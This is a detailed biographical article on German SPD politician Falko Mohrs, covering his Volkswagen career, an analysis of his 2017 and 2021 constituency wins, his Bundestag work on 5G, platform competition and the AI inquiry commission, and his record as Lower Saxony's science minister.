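# Falko Mohrs: from Volkswagen to the Bundestag and Lower Saxony's science ministry

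## Education, work at Volkswagen and election to the Bundestag

Falko Mohrs, born in Wolfsburg on 23 July 1984, is a German politician of the Social Democratic Party (SPD). He worked at Volkswagen before entering the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, where he sat from October 2017 to November 2022 and worked mainly on economic and digital policy. On 8 November 2022 he became Minister for Science and Culture in Lower Saxony. In May 2025 he also became chair of the Joint Science Conference (GWK), in which the federal and regional governments coordinate research funding, according to VolkswagenStiftung's *Falko Mohrs*, a short CV for a conference in February 2026. VolkswagenStiftung is a research foundation independent of the carmaker.

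Lower Saxony is one of Germany's 16 federal states, with its own parliament and government. According to the State of Lower Saxony, the state parliament elects the head of government by secret ballot, and the head of government appoints the ministers. Mohrs was therefore appointed as a minister, whereas the voters of his home constituency had elected him directly to the Bundestag.

In a Bundestag election every voter has two votes. The first goes to a local candidate, and in 2017 and 2021 the candidate with the most first votes won the constituency's seat, even with well under half of them. The second goes to a party's list of candidates in the state and mainly decides how many seats each party gets. If a party's constituency winners do not fill its share, people from its list take the remaining seats. Many voters split their two votes between different parties.

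Constituency 51, Helmstedt – Wolfsburg, covers Wolfsburg, the whole Helmstedt district and a few municipalities in neighbouring Gifhorn. Volkswagen has its headquarters in Wolfsburg, as Roland Berger's *Conversation with Thomas Schäfer on affordable EVs and Volkswagen's transformation* (2025) notes, and its main plant is there too. Daniela Cavallo, who chairs the company's works council, told a 2026 paper of the metalworkers' union IG Metall that for many people in the region the Golf is part of their family history. A Volkswagen career was a good qualification for a candidate here but hardly set one apart, since other holders of the seat had also worked in the car industry. Günter Lach of the Christian Democratic Union (CDU), who held it before Mohrs, had joined Volkswagen in 1970. Alexander Jordan, the CDU member since 2025, ran the Wolfsburg site of the car supplier Magna for 13 years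 and wrote his degree thesis at Volkswagen, according to his Bundestag biography.

### School, training and Volkswagen

Mohrs attended a Waldorf school, a type of school that follows Rudolf Steiner's ideas and emphasises the arts. In a 2023 interview, Mohrs and Greven's *»KI ist von Kreativität weit entfernt«*, he recalled acting and playing the flute there. Scouting seems to have taken up much more of his youth. He joined at six, led groups from 1999 and went as a leader to the World Scout Jamborees in Thailand in 2003 and Britain in 2007, according to his profile in *Youth delegates at the 64th GA session*, from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA). For several years he also ran a project with young Kosovars that aimed to set up Scouting in Prizren. The profile dates from 2009, when he was one of Germany's two youth delegates to the UN General Assembly.

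Mohrs trained as a freight-forwarding clerk (Speditionskaufmann). He also took a business degree, the Diplom-Kaufmann (FH), at a Fachhochschule, or university of applied sciences. Bachelor's and master's degrees have since largely replaced the Diplom in Germany. Niedersächsische Bibliographie's *Mohrs, Falko*, an entry in Lower Saxony's regional bibliography, lists his training, his degree and then his job in car assembly, but gives no years.

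In 2009, at 24, Mohrs was studying economics, "more precisely transport and logistic management", while working at the Volkswagen Group, according to UN DESA. Neither UN DESA nor the Niedersächsische Bibliographie names the college. As a student he had 660 euros a month to live on, according to *Wissenschaftsminister findet es „problematisch, wenn Studierende im Studium arbeiten müssen“*, a September 2026 interview about student finances in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung.

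The record of his next jobs is less clear. VolkswagenStiftung lists three before 2017: assistant to the managing director, head of a sub-department, and production coordinator "at Volkswagen AG in Wolfsburg". The last phrase could apply to all three posts or only the third. Volkswagen is an AG, a German public company led by a management board, while the title of managing director (Geschäftsführer) belongs to a GmbH, a private limited company. Mohrs may therefore have assisted the head of a Volkswagen subsidiary or of some other firm, though a loose English translation would explain the title equally well. UN DESA says he worked at the "Volkswagen Group" in 2009, which is consistent with a subsidiary, but it gives no job title, so his employer in the first two posts remains uncertain.

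Niedersächsische Bibliographie confirms his third post, as production coordinator (Fertigungskoordinator) in the assembly of the Touran, a compact people carrier, and the Tiguan, an SUV. He had commercial training and a business degree and had already run a sub-department, so the post doesn't show that he came to politics as an assembly worker. He belongs to IG Metall, like many Volkswagen employees.

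### Local offices

Mohrs first held office in local politics as founder and first president of a local youth parliament, according to UN DESA. He later sat on a municipal council. OpenSanctions, a database that includes people in public positions, dates this from 2013, but the date comes from Wikidata, which anyone can edit. The year is slightly odd because Lower Saxony held its regular local elections in 2011 and 2016. Mohrs could have filled a vacancy mid-term, which is common enough, but the date needs better support than a single database entry.

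The evidence is firmer for his seat on the supervisory board of the Hallenbad, a culture centre in Wolfsburg. Mohrs told Greven that he had held it for a long time as part of his work in local politics. Hallenbad GmbH appears on the city administration's organisation chart among the city's departments and companies. Councils commonly send members to the boards of such companies, so the post fits a council career, but it does not show when that career began.

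### The 2017 election

On 24 September 2017 Mohrs took the constituency from the CDU. He won 51,646 first votes (38.0%) to 47,416 (34.9%) for Lach, the sitting member, according to the final count by Lower Saxony's returning officer, *Endgültiges amtliches Ergebnis zur Wahl des Deutschen Bundestages der 19. Wahlperiode*. The CDU still led the SPD on second votes, by 34.6% to 30.0%.

Mohrs needed those first votes to enter the Bundestag, because he was 19th on the SPD's list in Lower Saxony and the last list seat went to the candidate in place 10. If he had lost and the party had kept its 20 seats in the state, his seat would have gone to the candidate in place 14, since those in places 11 to 13 had all won constituencies.

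The table shows the result alongside those of 2013 and 2021. The figures for 2013 and 2017 come from the Niedersächsische Landeswahlleiterin, and those for 2021 come from Stadt Wolfsburg's *Wahl zum 20. Deutschen Bundestag am 26.09.2021* (2021). The smaller parties are the right-wing Alternative for Germany (AfD), the liberal Free Democrats (FDP), the Left and the Greens.

| Share of valid votes (%) | 2013 first | 2013 second | 2017 first | 2017 second | 2021 first | 2021 second |
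|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPD | 38.7 | 34.8 | 38.0 | 30.0 | 42.1 | 35.1 |
| CDU | 44.7 | 41.1 | 34.9 | 34.6 | 26.6 | 24.6 |
| AfD | no candidate | 3.7 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| FDP | 1.4 | 3.6 | 5.7 | 8.1 | 7.6 | 10.1 |
| Left | 4.4 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Greens | 5.1 | 6.8 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 8.8 | 12.0 |

Mohrs may have won because he was more popular than his party. He received 10,906 more first votes than the SPD received second votes, a gap of 8.0 percentage points. The average gap for SPD candidates across Lower Saxony was 6.2 points, and the gap for the SPD's candidate in this constituency in 2013 was 3.9 points.

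The other explanation is that the CDU collapsed and supporters of smaller parties, who had no chance of electing their own candidates, gave Mohrs their first votes. The change since 2013 supports this fairly strongly. Mohrs won just 820 more votes than the SPD's previous candidate, on a higher turnout, and his share was 0.7 points lower. Lach lost 11,344 votes and 9.8 points. Mohrs's result would have fallen far short of Lach's in 2013.

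The AfD had no candidate here in 2013, so the 4,892 people who chose its list that year had to give their first vote to someone else or to nobody. Some presumably chose Lach, which would explain part of his loss. But even if all of them had, he would still have lost about 6,450 other votes by 2017. Without this decline in the CDU's vote, the seat would not have been within Mohrs's reach.

The decline may not have been enough on its own for Mohrs to win. In the rest of Lower Saxony, SPD candidates lost an average of 4.7 points of the first vote between 2013 and 2017, while Mohrs lost only 0.7. CDU candidates across the state ran an average of 3.4 points ahead of their party in 2017, but Lach ran only 0.3 ahead. If both men had had the average lead over their parties, Lach would have won about 38% and Mohrs about 36%, and the CDU would have kept the seat. This calculation is crude, but it suggests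 that the choice of candidates mattered in a contest that Mohrs won by 4,230 votes.

Mohrs ran 8.0 points ahead of his party, which was not unusual for a winning Social Democrat in this part of the Land. In neighbouring Braunschweig the SPD's Carola Reimann ran 11.6 points ahead, and in Salzgitter – Wolfenbüttel Sigmar Gabriel, then foreign minister, ran 10.4 points ahead, though both were far better known than Mohrs, a newcomer. His lead over the party does not necessarily mean that he had unusual personal appeal, because supporters of smaller parties have a reason to split their votes when an SPD candidate has a real chance of winning, whatever they think of the candidate.

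Mohrs's extra votes in 2017 could have come from supporters of several other parties. The FDP's candidate received 3,197 fewer votes than the party's list, the Greens' 1,968 fewer, the AfD's 1,005 fewer and the Left's 922 fewer. Another 5,189 people voted for the lists of parties that had no candidate in the constituency. Green and Left supporters are the most likely to vote for a Social Democratic candidate, but the two parties' combined shortfall of 2,890 is smaller than Mohrs's majority. He must have drawn on other groups too, unless many more Green and Left supporters switched than the net figures suggest.

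The FDP's figures are the most suggestive. In 2013 its candidate won 2,957 fewer votes than its list, while Lach won 4,572 more than the CDU's list, as one would expect if FDP supporters were giving him their first votes. Four years later the FDP's shortfall was slightly larger, but Lach's surplus had shrunk to 379. Either FDP supporters had stopped voting for him, or they still did and a similar number of CDU supporters voted for someone else. The AfD's new candidate complicates the comparison, because he or she will have kept some first votes that had gone to other candidates in 2013.

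The vote totals are not enough to decide between these possibilities, because the official count adds up first and second votes separately and does not show how any one person combined them. Lach's surplus of 379 could reflect a few hundred split ballots or many thousands that cancelled out. The totals also do not distinguish a Green supporter who voted for Mohrs because she admired him from one who wanted Lach out. The two explanations overlap, since a personal following would also consist largely of people who split their votes. Deciding between them would take a survey of the constituency's voters, or at least a count of how each ballot combined the two votes.

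### The 2021 election

Four years later Mohrs won by a much larger margin, with 54,349 first votes (42.1%) to 34,367 (26.6%) for the CDU's new candidate, Andreas Weber. His lead over his own party narrowed from 8.0 points to 7.0, as the SPD's second vote in the constituency rose by about five points and his first vote by about four. One might expect a term in office to have widened that lead if his personal appeal had been the main cause of the 2017 result. He no longer needed the lead to win, because the SPD's 45,414 second votes alone exceeded Weber's first votes by some 11,000.

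Vote-splitting also looks more conventional in 2021. The Greens' candidate, the former trade union leader Frank Bsirske, received 4,176 fewer votes than his party's list, and the FDP's Kristin Krumm received 3,307 fewer than hers. Mohrs received 8,935 more than the SPD's list, and Weber 2,540 more than the CDU's. This would fit the usual pattern of Green supporters helping the SPD candidate and FDP supporters helping the CDU's, although the Greens' shortfall is again too small to account for all of Mohrs's surplus.

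Stadt Wolfsburg's breakdown of the 2021 vote by area shows no sign of a large hometown advantage for Mohrs. He took 42.3% of first votes in the district of Helmstedt, 42.4% in the Gifhorn part of the constituency and, by subtraction, about 41.9% in Wolfsburg, where he was born, worked and held local office. He may still have had some personal support in Wolfsburg if the SPD's base was weaker there. Among the towns and municipalities of the Helmstedt district, his best result was 46.7% in Schöningen, where the SPD's list also did best.

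## Economic and digital policy in the Bundestag and the inquiry into AI

In the Bundestag, Mohrs sat on the Committee on Economic Affairs and Energy and the Committee on the Digital Agenda. He was also the SPD's rapporteur on the digital economy and 5G mobile networks. A rapporteur handles a subject for a parliamentary group, including working out its position and negotiating with other parties. This work can be influential, but an individual's contribution is hard to trace because the result usually appears as a resolution of the whole group or a law of the coalition. For most of Mohrs's time in parliament, the SPD was the junior coalition partner of Angela Merkel's CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU.

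In June 2021 the broadband trade association BREKO gave Mohrs an award as a "digital politician", citing his work on digitalisation and digital infrastructure in the Wolfsburg region and nationally (BREKO, 2021). The head of Stadtwerke Wolfsburg, the local utility company, presented it. The award suggests that network companies valued his work, but they had an interest in the policies he dealt with, and a federal election was three months away.

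### 5G and Huawei

The most divisive 5G question of those years was whether German operators could use equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Merkel's government wanted tougher certification and scrutiny of all suppliers without excluding any country or company, according to Reuters' *With or Without Huawei?* (2019). On 17 December 2019, the SPD's members of parliament backed a proposal that could effectively have shut out Huawei. The coalition then postponed its decision until 2020.

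The SPD members based their case on "digital sovereignty", roughly Europe's ability to control its own networks and technology. In the resolution they passed that day, *Ein digital souveränes Europa mit sicheren 5G-Netzen* (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, 2019), they argued that no country could achieve this alone. Their dispute with the government was partly about what a technical test can prove. Inspectors may find a flaw in a piece of equipment, but they cannot tell what a foreign government might later order the manufacturer to do.

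There were also serious arguments against excluding Huawei. The weekly newspaper Jungle World reported that only four companies in the world could build a 5G network at the time: Ericsson and Nokia from Europe, and Huawei and ZTE from China. The Chinese firms were cheaper and technically ahead. Excluding them would have left operators with two suppliers and higher costs, and could have delayed a network that self-driving cars and digital factories were expected to need. China's ambassador had also threatened economic sanctions if Germany shut Huawei out. This threat mattered in Wolfsburg because Volkswagen sold more cars in China than in any other country.

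As rapporteur on 5G, Mohrs probably contributed to the SPD's resolution. But a resolution records what a majority of the group could agree on, so it is not evidence of what he himself argued for.

German policy later moved partly towards the SPD's position. Under a compromise that the press reported in 2024, operators would remove critical Chinese components from their core networks by early 2026 and reduce them in the access networks, which connect phones to the core, by 2029. An earlier proposal had set the access network deadline at October 2026, according to a parliamentary question published by the Bundestag. The extra years suited the operators, since these components last about ten years on average and many would have needed replacing anyway. Debate continued in March 2026, when the federal government (Bundesregierung, 2026) answered an AfD question about data leaking through Huawei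 equipment.

### Competition law for platforms

Mohrs also worked on the digital economy, which led him to join a government commission on large online platforms. Peter Altmaier, the CDU economics minister, set up the Commission on Competition Law 4.0 in September 2018 to recommend changes to EU competition law. Its three chairs presented the results a year later in *A new competition framework for the digital economy* (Schallbruch, Schweitzer and Wambach, 2019). The report names Mohrs on the page that introduces the commission, which may be why a library catalogue links him to the report.

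However, Wambach (2019), in *A New Framework for a Competitive Digital Economy*, a set of slides for a talk in Brussels, listed him as a member "without voting rights", along with Hansjörg Durz and Matthias Heider of the CDU/CSU. The chairs and six other members, mostly lawyers and economists, made the decisions. Mohrs could take part in the discussions, but the 22 recommendations do not necessarily reflect his views.

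Platforms become more useful as more people join them, and the commission's main worry was that one with an early lead could become very hard to challenge before a competition authority had finished its case. Wambach warned that failing to act in time comes "at a particularly high price" in such markets. The commission proposed an EU regulation with a code of conduct for dominant platforms above a certain size. It also wanted to ban platforms from favouring their own services, so that an online marketplace could not place its own products above those of other sellers. Users would be able to move their data to a competitor in real time.

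The commission was more cautious about mergers and saw no current need to change the thresholds at which the EU examines them, although it shared the concern that large companies were buying start-ups to remove future rivals. Even the platform regulation passed only by majority vote, as did a proposal for a new EU agency to gather information on digital markets.

Industry associations were wary. The internet industry association eco (2019) argued against disproportionate burdens on platforms, including those with great market power. Bitkom (2019), which represents digital companies, welcomed the plan to give firms more legal certainty when they cooperate, but called for particular care with new rights of access to data. The usual argument for such care is that companies have less reason to invest in collecting data if their competitors can demand it. The EU nevertheless adopted the Digital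 Markets Act in 2022, which was broadly the kind of law the commission wanted.

### The AI inquiry commission

A Bundestag inquiry commission, or Enquete-Kommission, brings members of parliament and outside experts together to study a subject and make recommendations, but it cannot pass laws. The CDU/CSU, SPD, FDP and Left set up the AI commission on 28 June 2018, according to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist was wir daraus machen* (2018). It had 19 politicians and 19 experts, and first met on 27 September that year. The SPD's four experts were a robotics researcher, a leader of the service workers' union ver.di and two people from digital policy associations, according to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *SPD stellt Sachverständige für Enquete Kommission "Künstliche Intelligenz" vor* (2018).

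The commission published its final report of about 800 pages on 28 October 2020, after 94 meetings of the full commission and its six project groups. Schröder and Röspel (2020), two of the commission's SPD members, counted 71 dissenting opinions in the report and six replies to them. Lothar Schröder was the expert from ver.di, and René Röspel was the SPD's spokesman on the commission.

Mohrs belonged to the project groups on the economy and on mobility and was a substitute in the one on media, according to the Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), a membership list from June. A seat in a project group did not necessarily make him one of the commission's 38 ordinary members. The list names 32 members of parliament as ordinary members of project groups, but the commission had only 19 seats for politicians, so at least 13 of the 32 were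 substitutes in the full commission or had no seat there. Mohrs may have been one of them.

His two main groups suited his studies in transport and logistics and his work in car production. The group on work, education and research, which dealt with the subject that mattered most to the SPD, was not one of them.

#### The economy group

The economy group met from February to September 2019 under Ronja Kemmer of the CDU. Its members thought Germany had excellent basic research in AI but was slow to turn it into products. The federal government planned to spend three billion euros on AI by 2025, more than other European countries but little by Chinese or American standards. According to the Bundestag's summary of the group's provisional results, the majority wanted more public money for start-ups, applied research and the use of AI in small and medium-sized companies.

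The group also proposed regulatory sandboxes, where researchers could test AI in real conditions under lighter rules before anyone decided whether to change the law for the whole country. A particular hospital or stretch of motorway might serve as one. Third, the group recommended adapting competition law, with clear rules of conduct for dominant platforms, and referred directly to the work of the Commission on Competition Law 4.0.

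#### The mobility group

The mobility group, led by Daniela Kluckert of the FDP, met from October 2019 to July 2020. One of its priorities was to expand mobile networks faster, including 5G, because many uses of AI in transport would otherwise remain impossible. In rural areas, the group wanted to turn public transport trials into regular services, for example on fixed routes between transport hubs, and to use more self-driving public vehicles.

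The Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Mobilität“* (2020) was more careful about liability for self-driving cars. It said lawmakers should check which existing rules covered an accident before deciding where new ones were needed. The group also wanted European rules of conduct to stop mobility platforms from entrenching monopolies. It noted that the pandemic had made some of the forecasts it used out of date.

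Platform rules came up in all three bodies, and Mohrs was the only member of the competition commission who sat in both project groups. He may have brought the idea from one body to the next, but the competition report was public, Durz also sat in the economy group, and any member could have raised it. The summaries give each group's majority position without attributing proposals to individuals, so they are not evidence of Mohrs's personal views.

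### Where the SPD differed from other parties

The economy group's summary listed obstacles to collecting and processing personal data among the problems holding back AI in Germany and Europe. In a footnote, the SPD and the Greens rejected the idea that protecting such data was an obstacle. Mohrs was one of three SPD members of the group, so the objection was formally his too, but the footnote does not show whether he pushed for it or merely went along.

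The full commission's final position was fairly close to the SPD's on this point. It recommended keeping the balance between data protection and innovation in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in a passage that Schröder and Röspel reprinted. Codes of conduct and certification could clarify how the regulation applied to AI where companies were unsure.

A second footnote records a minority view that the state should fund only AI that serves the common good. This resembles the SPD's slogan that AI's added value must be social, but the group did not say who held the view, and members of the Left or the Greens could just as well have held it.

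In the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Arbeit mit KI und trotz KI* (2020), Röspel called work the party's central theme in the inquiry and named three means of protecting employees: transparency, training and co-determination, which gives employees a say in company decisions, partly through elected works councils. The CDU's Andreas Steier, also a member of the commission, said his side aimed to balance opportunity and safety. He too thought that AI must serve people, so the parties disagreed less about this than about how much power employees should have when a company introduces AI.

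The SPD was open to the technology. In the SPD parliamentary group's *Der Mehrwert von KI muss sozial sein* (2019), Röspel said the commission's task was to show that AI could offer more opportunities than risks, and complained that some members had not understood this. He cited a government estimate that 1.8 million jobs would disappear in the coming years while AI created 2.3 million new ones. People who lost their jobs would not necessarily get the new ones, so the SPD strongly emphasized training.

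One measure of the SPD's success is Schröder's comparison of the final report with 21 demands from ver.di. He found full agreement on 15, partial agreement on four and none on two, which were state-supported part-time work for people in training and protection for whistleblowers. This result overstates the SPD's success, partly because Schröder, a former member of the union's executive board, was assessing his own work. Some of the demands were also easy to accept. One of the 15 was that AI should create more jobs than it destroys, an aim that almost anyone can support, though no commission can guarantee it.

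Röspel listed more modest successes in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (2020): research on AI and the labour market, research on how people and machines work together, a public debate about the future of social security, and stronger co-determination. Only the last would directly have given employees more power. In May 2021, in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Betriebsräte* (2021), Röspel and Daniela Kolbe, the SPD member who chaired the commission, credited the government's new law on works councils with first steps towards stronger co-determination.

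The emphasis on research was understandable because there was still little to observe. Only 6% of companies in Germany used AI in 2020, according to the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Arbeit, Bildung, Forschung“* (2020).

Reactions to the final report were mixed. Bitkom (2020) praised it as a reference work of lasting value. Hoffmann (2020), in the Jungle World article *Nicht besonders clever*, found its answers on AI in journalism unconvincing. Halfway through the inquiry, the Greens had argued that such a commission can have an effect only if the government examines its recommendations carefully and acts on them quickly. They made this argument in a question printed with the Bundesregierung's *Umsetzung der Handlungsempfehlungen aus der ersten Halbzeit der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz*.

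### The 2021 coalition talks

The SPD's coalition talks with the Greens and the FDP after the September 2021 election gave Mohrs a more direct chance to influence government policy. He joined the SPD's delegation in the working group on digital innovation and infrastructure, which Jens Zimmermann of the SPD, Malte Spitz of the Greens and Andreas Pinkwart of the FDP led together. The appointment fitted his work as a rapporteur on 5G and the digital economy and suggests that his party trusted him with the subject. Like the project groups, the working group produced a joint text, so his membership does not show which parts were his. He left the Bundestag about a year later.

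### His own views on AI, work and copyright

Mohrs gave his own views on AI in an interview in May 2023, six months after becoming a minister in Lower Saxony. ChatGPT had recently made the technology popular, and the journalist Ludwig Greven asked him in the cultural policy newspaper *Politik & Kultur* whether AI would displace artists. Mohrs said he had only very limited worries about this. He said AI complemented and extended human intelligence and creativity rather than replacing them, and that responsibility must ultimately lie with people.

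The inquiry's final report also includes that last point, in the statement that only a human being can bear responsibility. The idea was widely accepted in German AI policy, so his agreement with it does not set him apart from other politicians.

His example was Rembrandt's *Night Watch*, which was cut down in 1715 to fit into Amsterdam's town hall. Much later, people used AI to work out what the missing parts might have looked like, based on the surviving picture, other works by Rembrandt and a small copy by another artist. Mohrs acknowledged that nobody knows exactly how Rembrandt painted them. The example supports his claim that AI can extend what people see, but it is convenient because no living painter stood to lose a commission, while an illustrator could lose work if a client can get a usable picture from a machine.

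Mohrs had said that people should shape new technology instead of demonising it, and that burning mechanical looms had not stopped their spread. Greven objected that the looms did put many weavers out of work, and that graphic designers now feared clients would turn to AI because it was cheaper. Mohrs replied that AI would change creative work without making creative people superfluous, and that politics should enable people to use it responsibly and profitably.

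This does not fully answer the objection. Cloth-making survived the mechanical loom, but many hand weavers lost their livelihoods. There could likewise still be graphic designers in twenty years even if far fewer people could make a living from design. Training helps those who can move to new tasks, but it does little for someone whose clients need less work done.

Greven also asked whether AI could be creative at all. Mohrs said it could make something new from what it had learned, but as of May 2023 it was far from creative achievements of its own.

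Mohrs was much less definite about copyright. In their conversation, Greven asked whether the state should secure a share of the revenue for the writers, musicians and artists whose work AI companies were using. Mohrs answered that politicians had to create a framework for both the use of data and the protection of authors, and that a great deal of work remained. He did not commit to payments. He also did not say who should count as the author of something an AI system had produced, a question on which he thought Germany was only at the very beginning.

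## Minister for Science and Culture in Lower Saxony

After Lower Saxony's election in October 2022, Mohrs joined the team leading the SPD's delegation in coalition talks with the Greens. On 8 November he became minister under Stephan Weil of the SPD, the Minister-President (head of the state government). He succeeded Björn Thümler of the CDU, which had governed with the SPD since 2017 and now entered opposition. Because Germany does not normally hold by-elections, Mohrs's Bundestag seat went to Alexander Bartz from the SPD's list, even though Mohrs had won it in his constituency.

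Olaf Lies, also of the SPD, succeeded Weil in May 2025 and kept Mohrs in the post.

### What the ministry controls

The ministry has departments for research, universities and culture, and a fourth for internal administration and building, according to its organisation chart, *Organisationsplan des Niedersächsischen Ministeriums für Wissenschaft und Kultur* (2026). Mohrs is responsible for traditional universities, medical schools, art colleges and universities of applied sciences. He is also responsible for theatres, museums, monuments and adult education, but not for schools, which belong to a separate ministry. A special unit deals with new buildings for the university hospitals.

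His power over the universities is limited, because academic freedom under German law includes a right to self-government. Göttingen, Lüneburg, Hildesheim and Leibniz University Hannover are also foundations, which gives them more independence than ordinary state universities. A minister can fund a university, propose changes to the law it works under and check that it obeys that law, but he has much less influence over how its faculties are organised or how well its staff and president work together.

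### National roles

In January 2023 Mohrs became chair of the Kulturministerkonferenz, the conference of culture ministers. Some biographical accounts instead list him as chair of the education ministers' conference, the Kultusministerkonferenz, since 2023, almost certainly because the two names are so similar. In a press release of 16 January 2023, the Land government announced that he was taking over the culture ministers' conference, and Berlin held the presidency of the education ministers' conference that year.

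After the federal election of February 2025, he represented the SPD in the working group on education, research and innovation during the party's talks with the CDU/CSU. Karin Prien of the CDU, Katrin Staffler of the CSU and Oliver Kaczmarek of the SPD led the group. He became chair of the Joint Science Conference in May 2025, which gave him a central role in national research funding, although the chair needs the agreement of the federal government and the other Länder to get anything done.

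### Money for culture, universities and technology

In 2023 the state made 27 million euros of aid available to cultural institutions and adult education, and another 50 million to the events industry. Such aid can help institutions through a bad year, but it does not settle their longer-term funding, which the CDU later took up. In September 2025, a CDU motion before the science and culture committee of the Landtag, the state parliament, called for the existing law on cultural funding to be implemented "consistently" at last, according to the committee's minutes (Niedersächsischer Landtag, *Niederschrift über die 47*, 2025).

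Research grants are a more regular part of his work. One round in 2025 awarded 53.5 million euros to research in Lower Saxony, according to the state's veterinary university (TiHo Hannover, 2025). It included 5.4 million euros for a University of Oldenburg project on medical care in the rural north-west, where a single central hospital is planned for East Frisia. The researchers are to study how such a hospital and remote consultations can help patients who live far from a doctor.

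The largest sum came in July 2026, when the state government announced about 627 million euros for university buildings, modernisation and equipment. This is in addition to regular funding and comes from the federal special fund, according to the Walsroder Zeitung's *Warum Mohrs eine Ministeriumsreform plötzlich stoppte*. The federal government set up the fund in 2025 to borrow 500 billion euros for infrastructure and climate protection, with 100 billion going to the Länder and their municipalities. ntv's *Land investiert in Hochschulen* (2026) reports that the plans include canteens, laboratories and seminar rooms, and that Mohrs said all 18 universities would benefit.

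The case for his record rests mainly on this programme. An even split would give each university about 35 million euros, enough for a substantial building or a number of repairs, though the actual shares will presumably differ considerably. It is harder to judge how much credit Mohrs deserves. Every Land received a share of the federal money, so some new investment was likely under any minister. But Lower Saxony could have spent its share on roads, schools or hospitals, and a science minister has to argue for universities against other ministers who also want the money.

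On 30 September 2026 the Land government also presented a plan to bundle its support for new technologies. It wants to help young companies grow, turn research results into jobs more quickly and remove obstacles, but it did not say how much money would be available, according to ntv's *Niedersachsen will Zukunftstechnologien gezielter fördern* (2026). Without a figure, it is impossible to tell whether companies will get more support or the same support through fewer offices. Fewer offices could still help small firms that have no staff to handle the paperwork. In September 2025 the science committee had already discussed a CDU bill to promote start-ups from universities.

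### The attack of December 2025

The opposition CDU brought its criticisms together in the Landtag's question time on 18 December 2025. Citing crises, conflicts and stalled legislation, it asked how the government meant to ensure reliability in Mohrs's field. Silke Lesemann, the SPD group's spokeswoman on science and culture, defended the government. In *Krisen, Konflikte und stockende Gesetzgebung* (2025), she accused the CDU's Jörg Hillmer of an oddly arrogant attack and addressed the charges in turn.

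#### Conflicts inside universities

In its first charge, the CDU linked Mohrs to moves to vote university leaders out of office. Lesemann answered that the cases had little in common, since the universities differed in size, structure and the people involved. She added that university leaders must sometimes be able to push through unpopular decisions, but not at the expense of academics' right to organise their own affairs.

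When the leadership of Ostfalia, a university of applied sciences with a campus in Wolfsburg, drew up a "renewal strategy", the ministry took note of it but did not intervene, because the law required nothing more at that stage. In summer 2025 the ministry began to hear complaints from various parts of the university about planned changes to the faculties and poor communication. It then held talks, including with the university's president, according to its answer to a parliamentary question published by the Niedersächsischer Landtag.

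This is a reasonable account of the law. A minister who rewrote a university's plans for its faculties would invite a different and probably more serious complaint. The account is less convincing as a full answer to the CDU, because a ministry can ask questions before anyone complains, and a plan to reorganise faculties is bound to cause friction. The fair criticism of Mohrs is that his ministry may have acted late, though others made the decisions that started the conflict.

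#### The university hospitals

Lesemann's strongest evidence concerned the new hospital buildings for Hannover Medical School (MHH) and the University Medical Center Göttingen. She said there was no agreed timetable for starting construction when Mohrs took office. By the end of 2025 the planners were preparing building applications, and construction was planned for 2028. The state had also put more money into the special fund for the two sites. She pointed out that Ulf Thiele, a CDU member, had praised Mohrs in the budget committee for the progress, which is stronger evidence than praise from Mohrs's own party.

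Just a week earlier, however, the science committee had heard that the building company had found the preliminary design for the Hannover hospital incomplete and over the agreed cost ceiling. The planners had delivered the design on 24 October 2025, a week late, and the company sent them a notice of defects, according to minutes from the Niedersächsischer Landtag (2025). The delay hardly matters in a project of this size. The cost is more serious, because either the planners have to make the hospital smaller or simpler, or the Land has to find more money.

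Both accounts can be true. Mohrs seems to have advanced the projects he inherited, but one still had an unsolved cost problem three years into his term. He can press for a timetable and ask the Landtag for funds, but the quality of a preliminary design depends mostly on the planners and the building company. The need is not in dispute. In February 2026, the committee heard that the children's clinic was one of the MHH buildings most in need of renovation (minutes, Niedersächsischer Landtag, 2026).

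#### Slow legislation

The CDU also complained that Mohrs was slow to change the law. It had introduced a bill to give universities disciplinary powers, partly in response to antisemitism on campus. Lesemann called the bill hastily drafted and said it protected only students, although teaching staff also face antisemitism. She promised that the coalition would produce a legally sound version.

Her objection to the bill is substantial, since a lecturer can be a target as easily as a student, but it does not answer the complaint about speed. The opposition had a draft in December 2025, while the government was still working on its own despite having a ministry to write it. Lesemann also said that an official appointed by Mohrs had made progress at Marienburg Castle, near Hannover, but she gave no details that would let anyone check this.

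### Staffing and the halted reform

Two days before the debate, the newspaper Hannoversche Allgemeine Zeitung had reported that staff criticised the way Mohrs ran the ministry. It also reported that the number of posts in his immediate circle had grown by about a third since the previous term, and that the ministry could therefore no longer advertise vacancies in its departments. The CDU's Lukas Reinken took up the report in a parliamentary question. In its reply, printed in *Tatsächlicher Personalbestand des Ministeriums für Wissenschaft und Kultur im Jahr 2025* (Reinken, 2026), the ministry denied that it had exceeded its staff limit. It said Mohrs had told the Landtag only that his personnel office had warned him in summer 2025 of a possible overrun.

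The figures support the denial of an overrun, though narrowly. The budget allowed the ministry 205.64 full-time equivalents in 2025, and it used an average of 204.18. The warning had led the ministry to lend eight employees to museums, universities and other institutions for a few months in the autumn, in some cases for only part of their hours. This saved 1.45 full-time equivalents over the year and about 119,000 euros. Without these loans, the average would have been about 205.63, almost exactly at the limit.

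Mohrs had also told the Landtag that the specialist departments had more staff than in 2022. The ministry's figures for individual units, added together, support this. The three departments for research, universities and culture had about 104 full-time equivalents at the start of 2022, 106 when he took office and 112 in December 2025. The ministry cautioned against comparisons with November 2022 because it had kept posts vacant before the change of government, but the increase is even larger when measured from January 2022. The increase does not refute the newspaper, because the minister's circle could have grown faster than the departments, and a department can be larger than before and still have gaps.

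On 26 May 2026, Lower Saxony's government announced that it would take the ministry's units for personnel, budget and building out of the fourth department and put them directly under the state secretary, the ministry's most senior official after the minister. The change was meant to speed up building and renovation by removing one level of decision-making, as large investments in the universities were approaching. The government said the change would need no extra money or posts.

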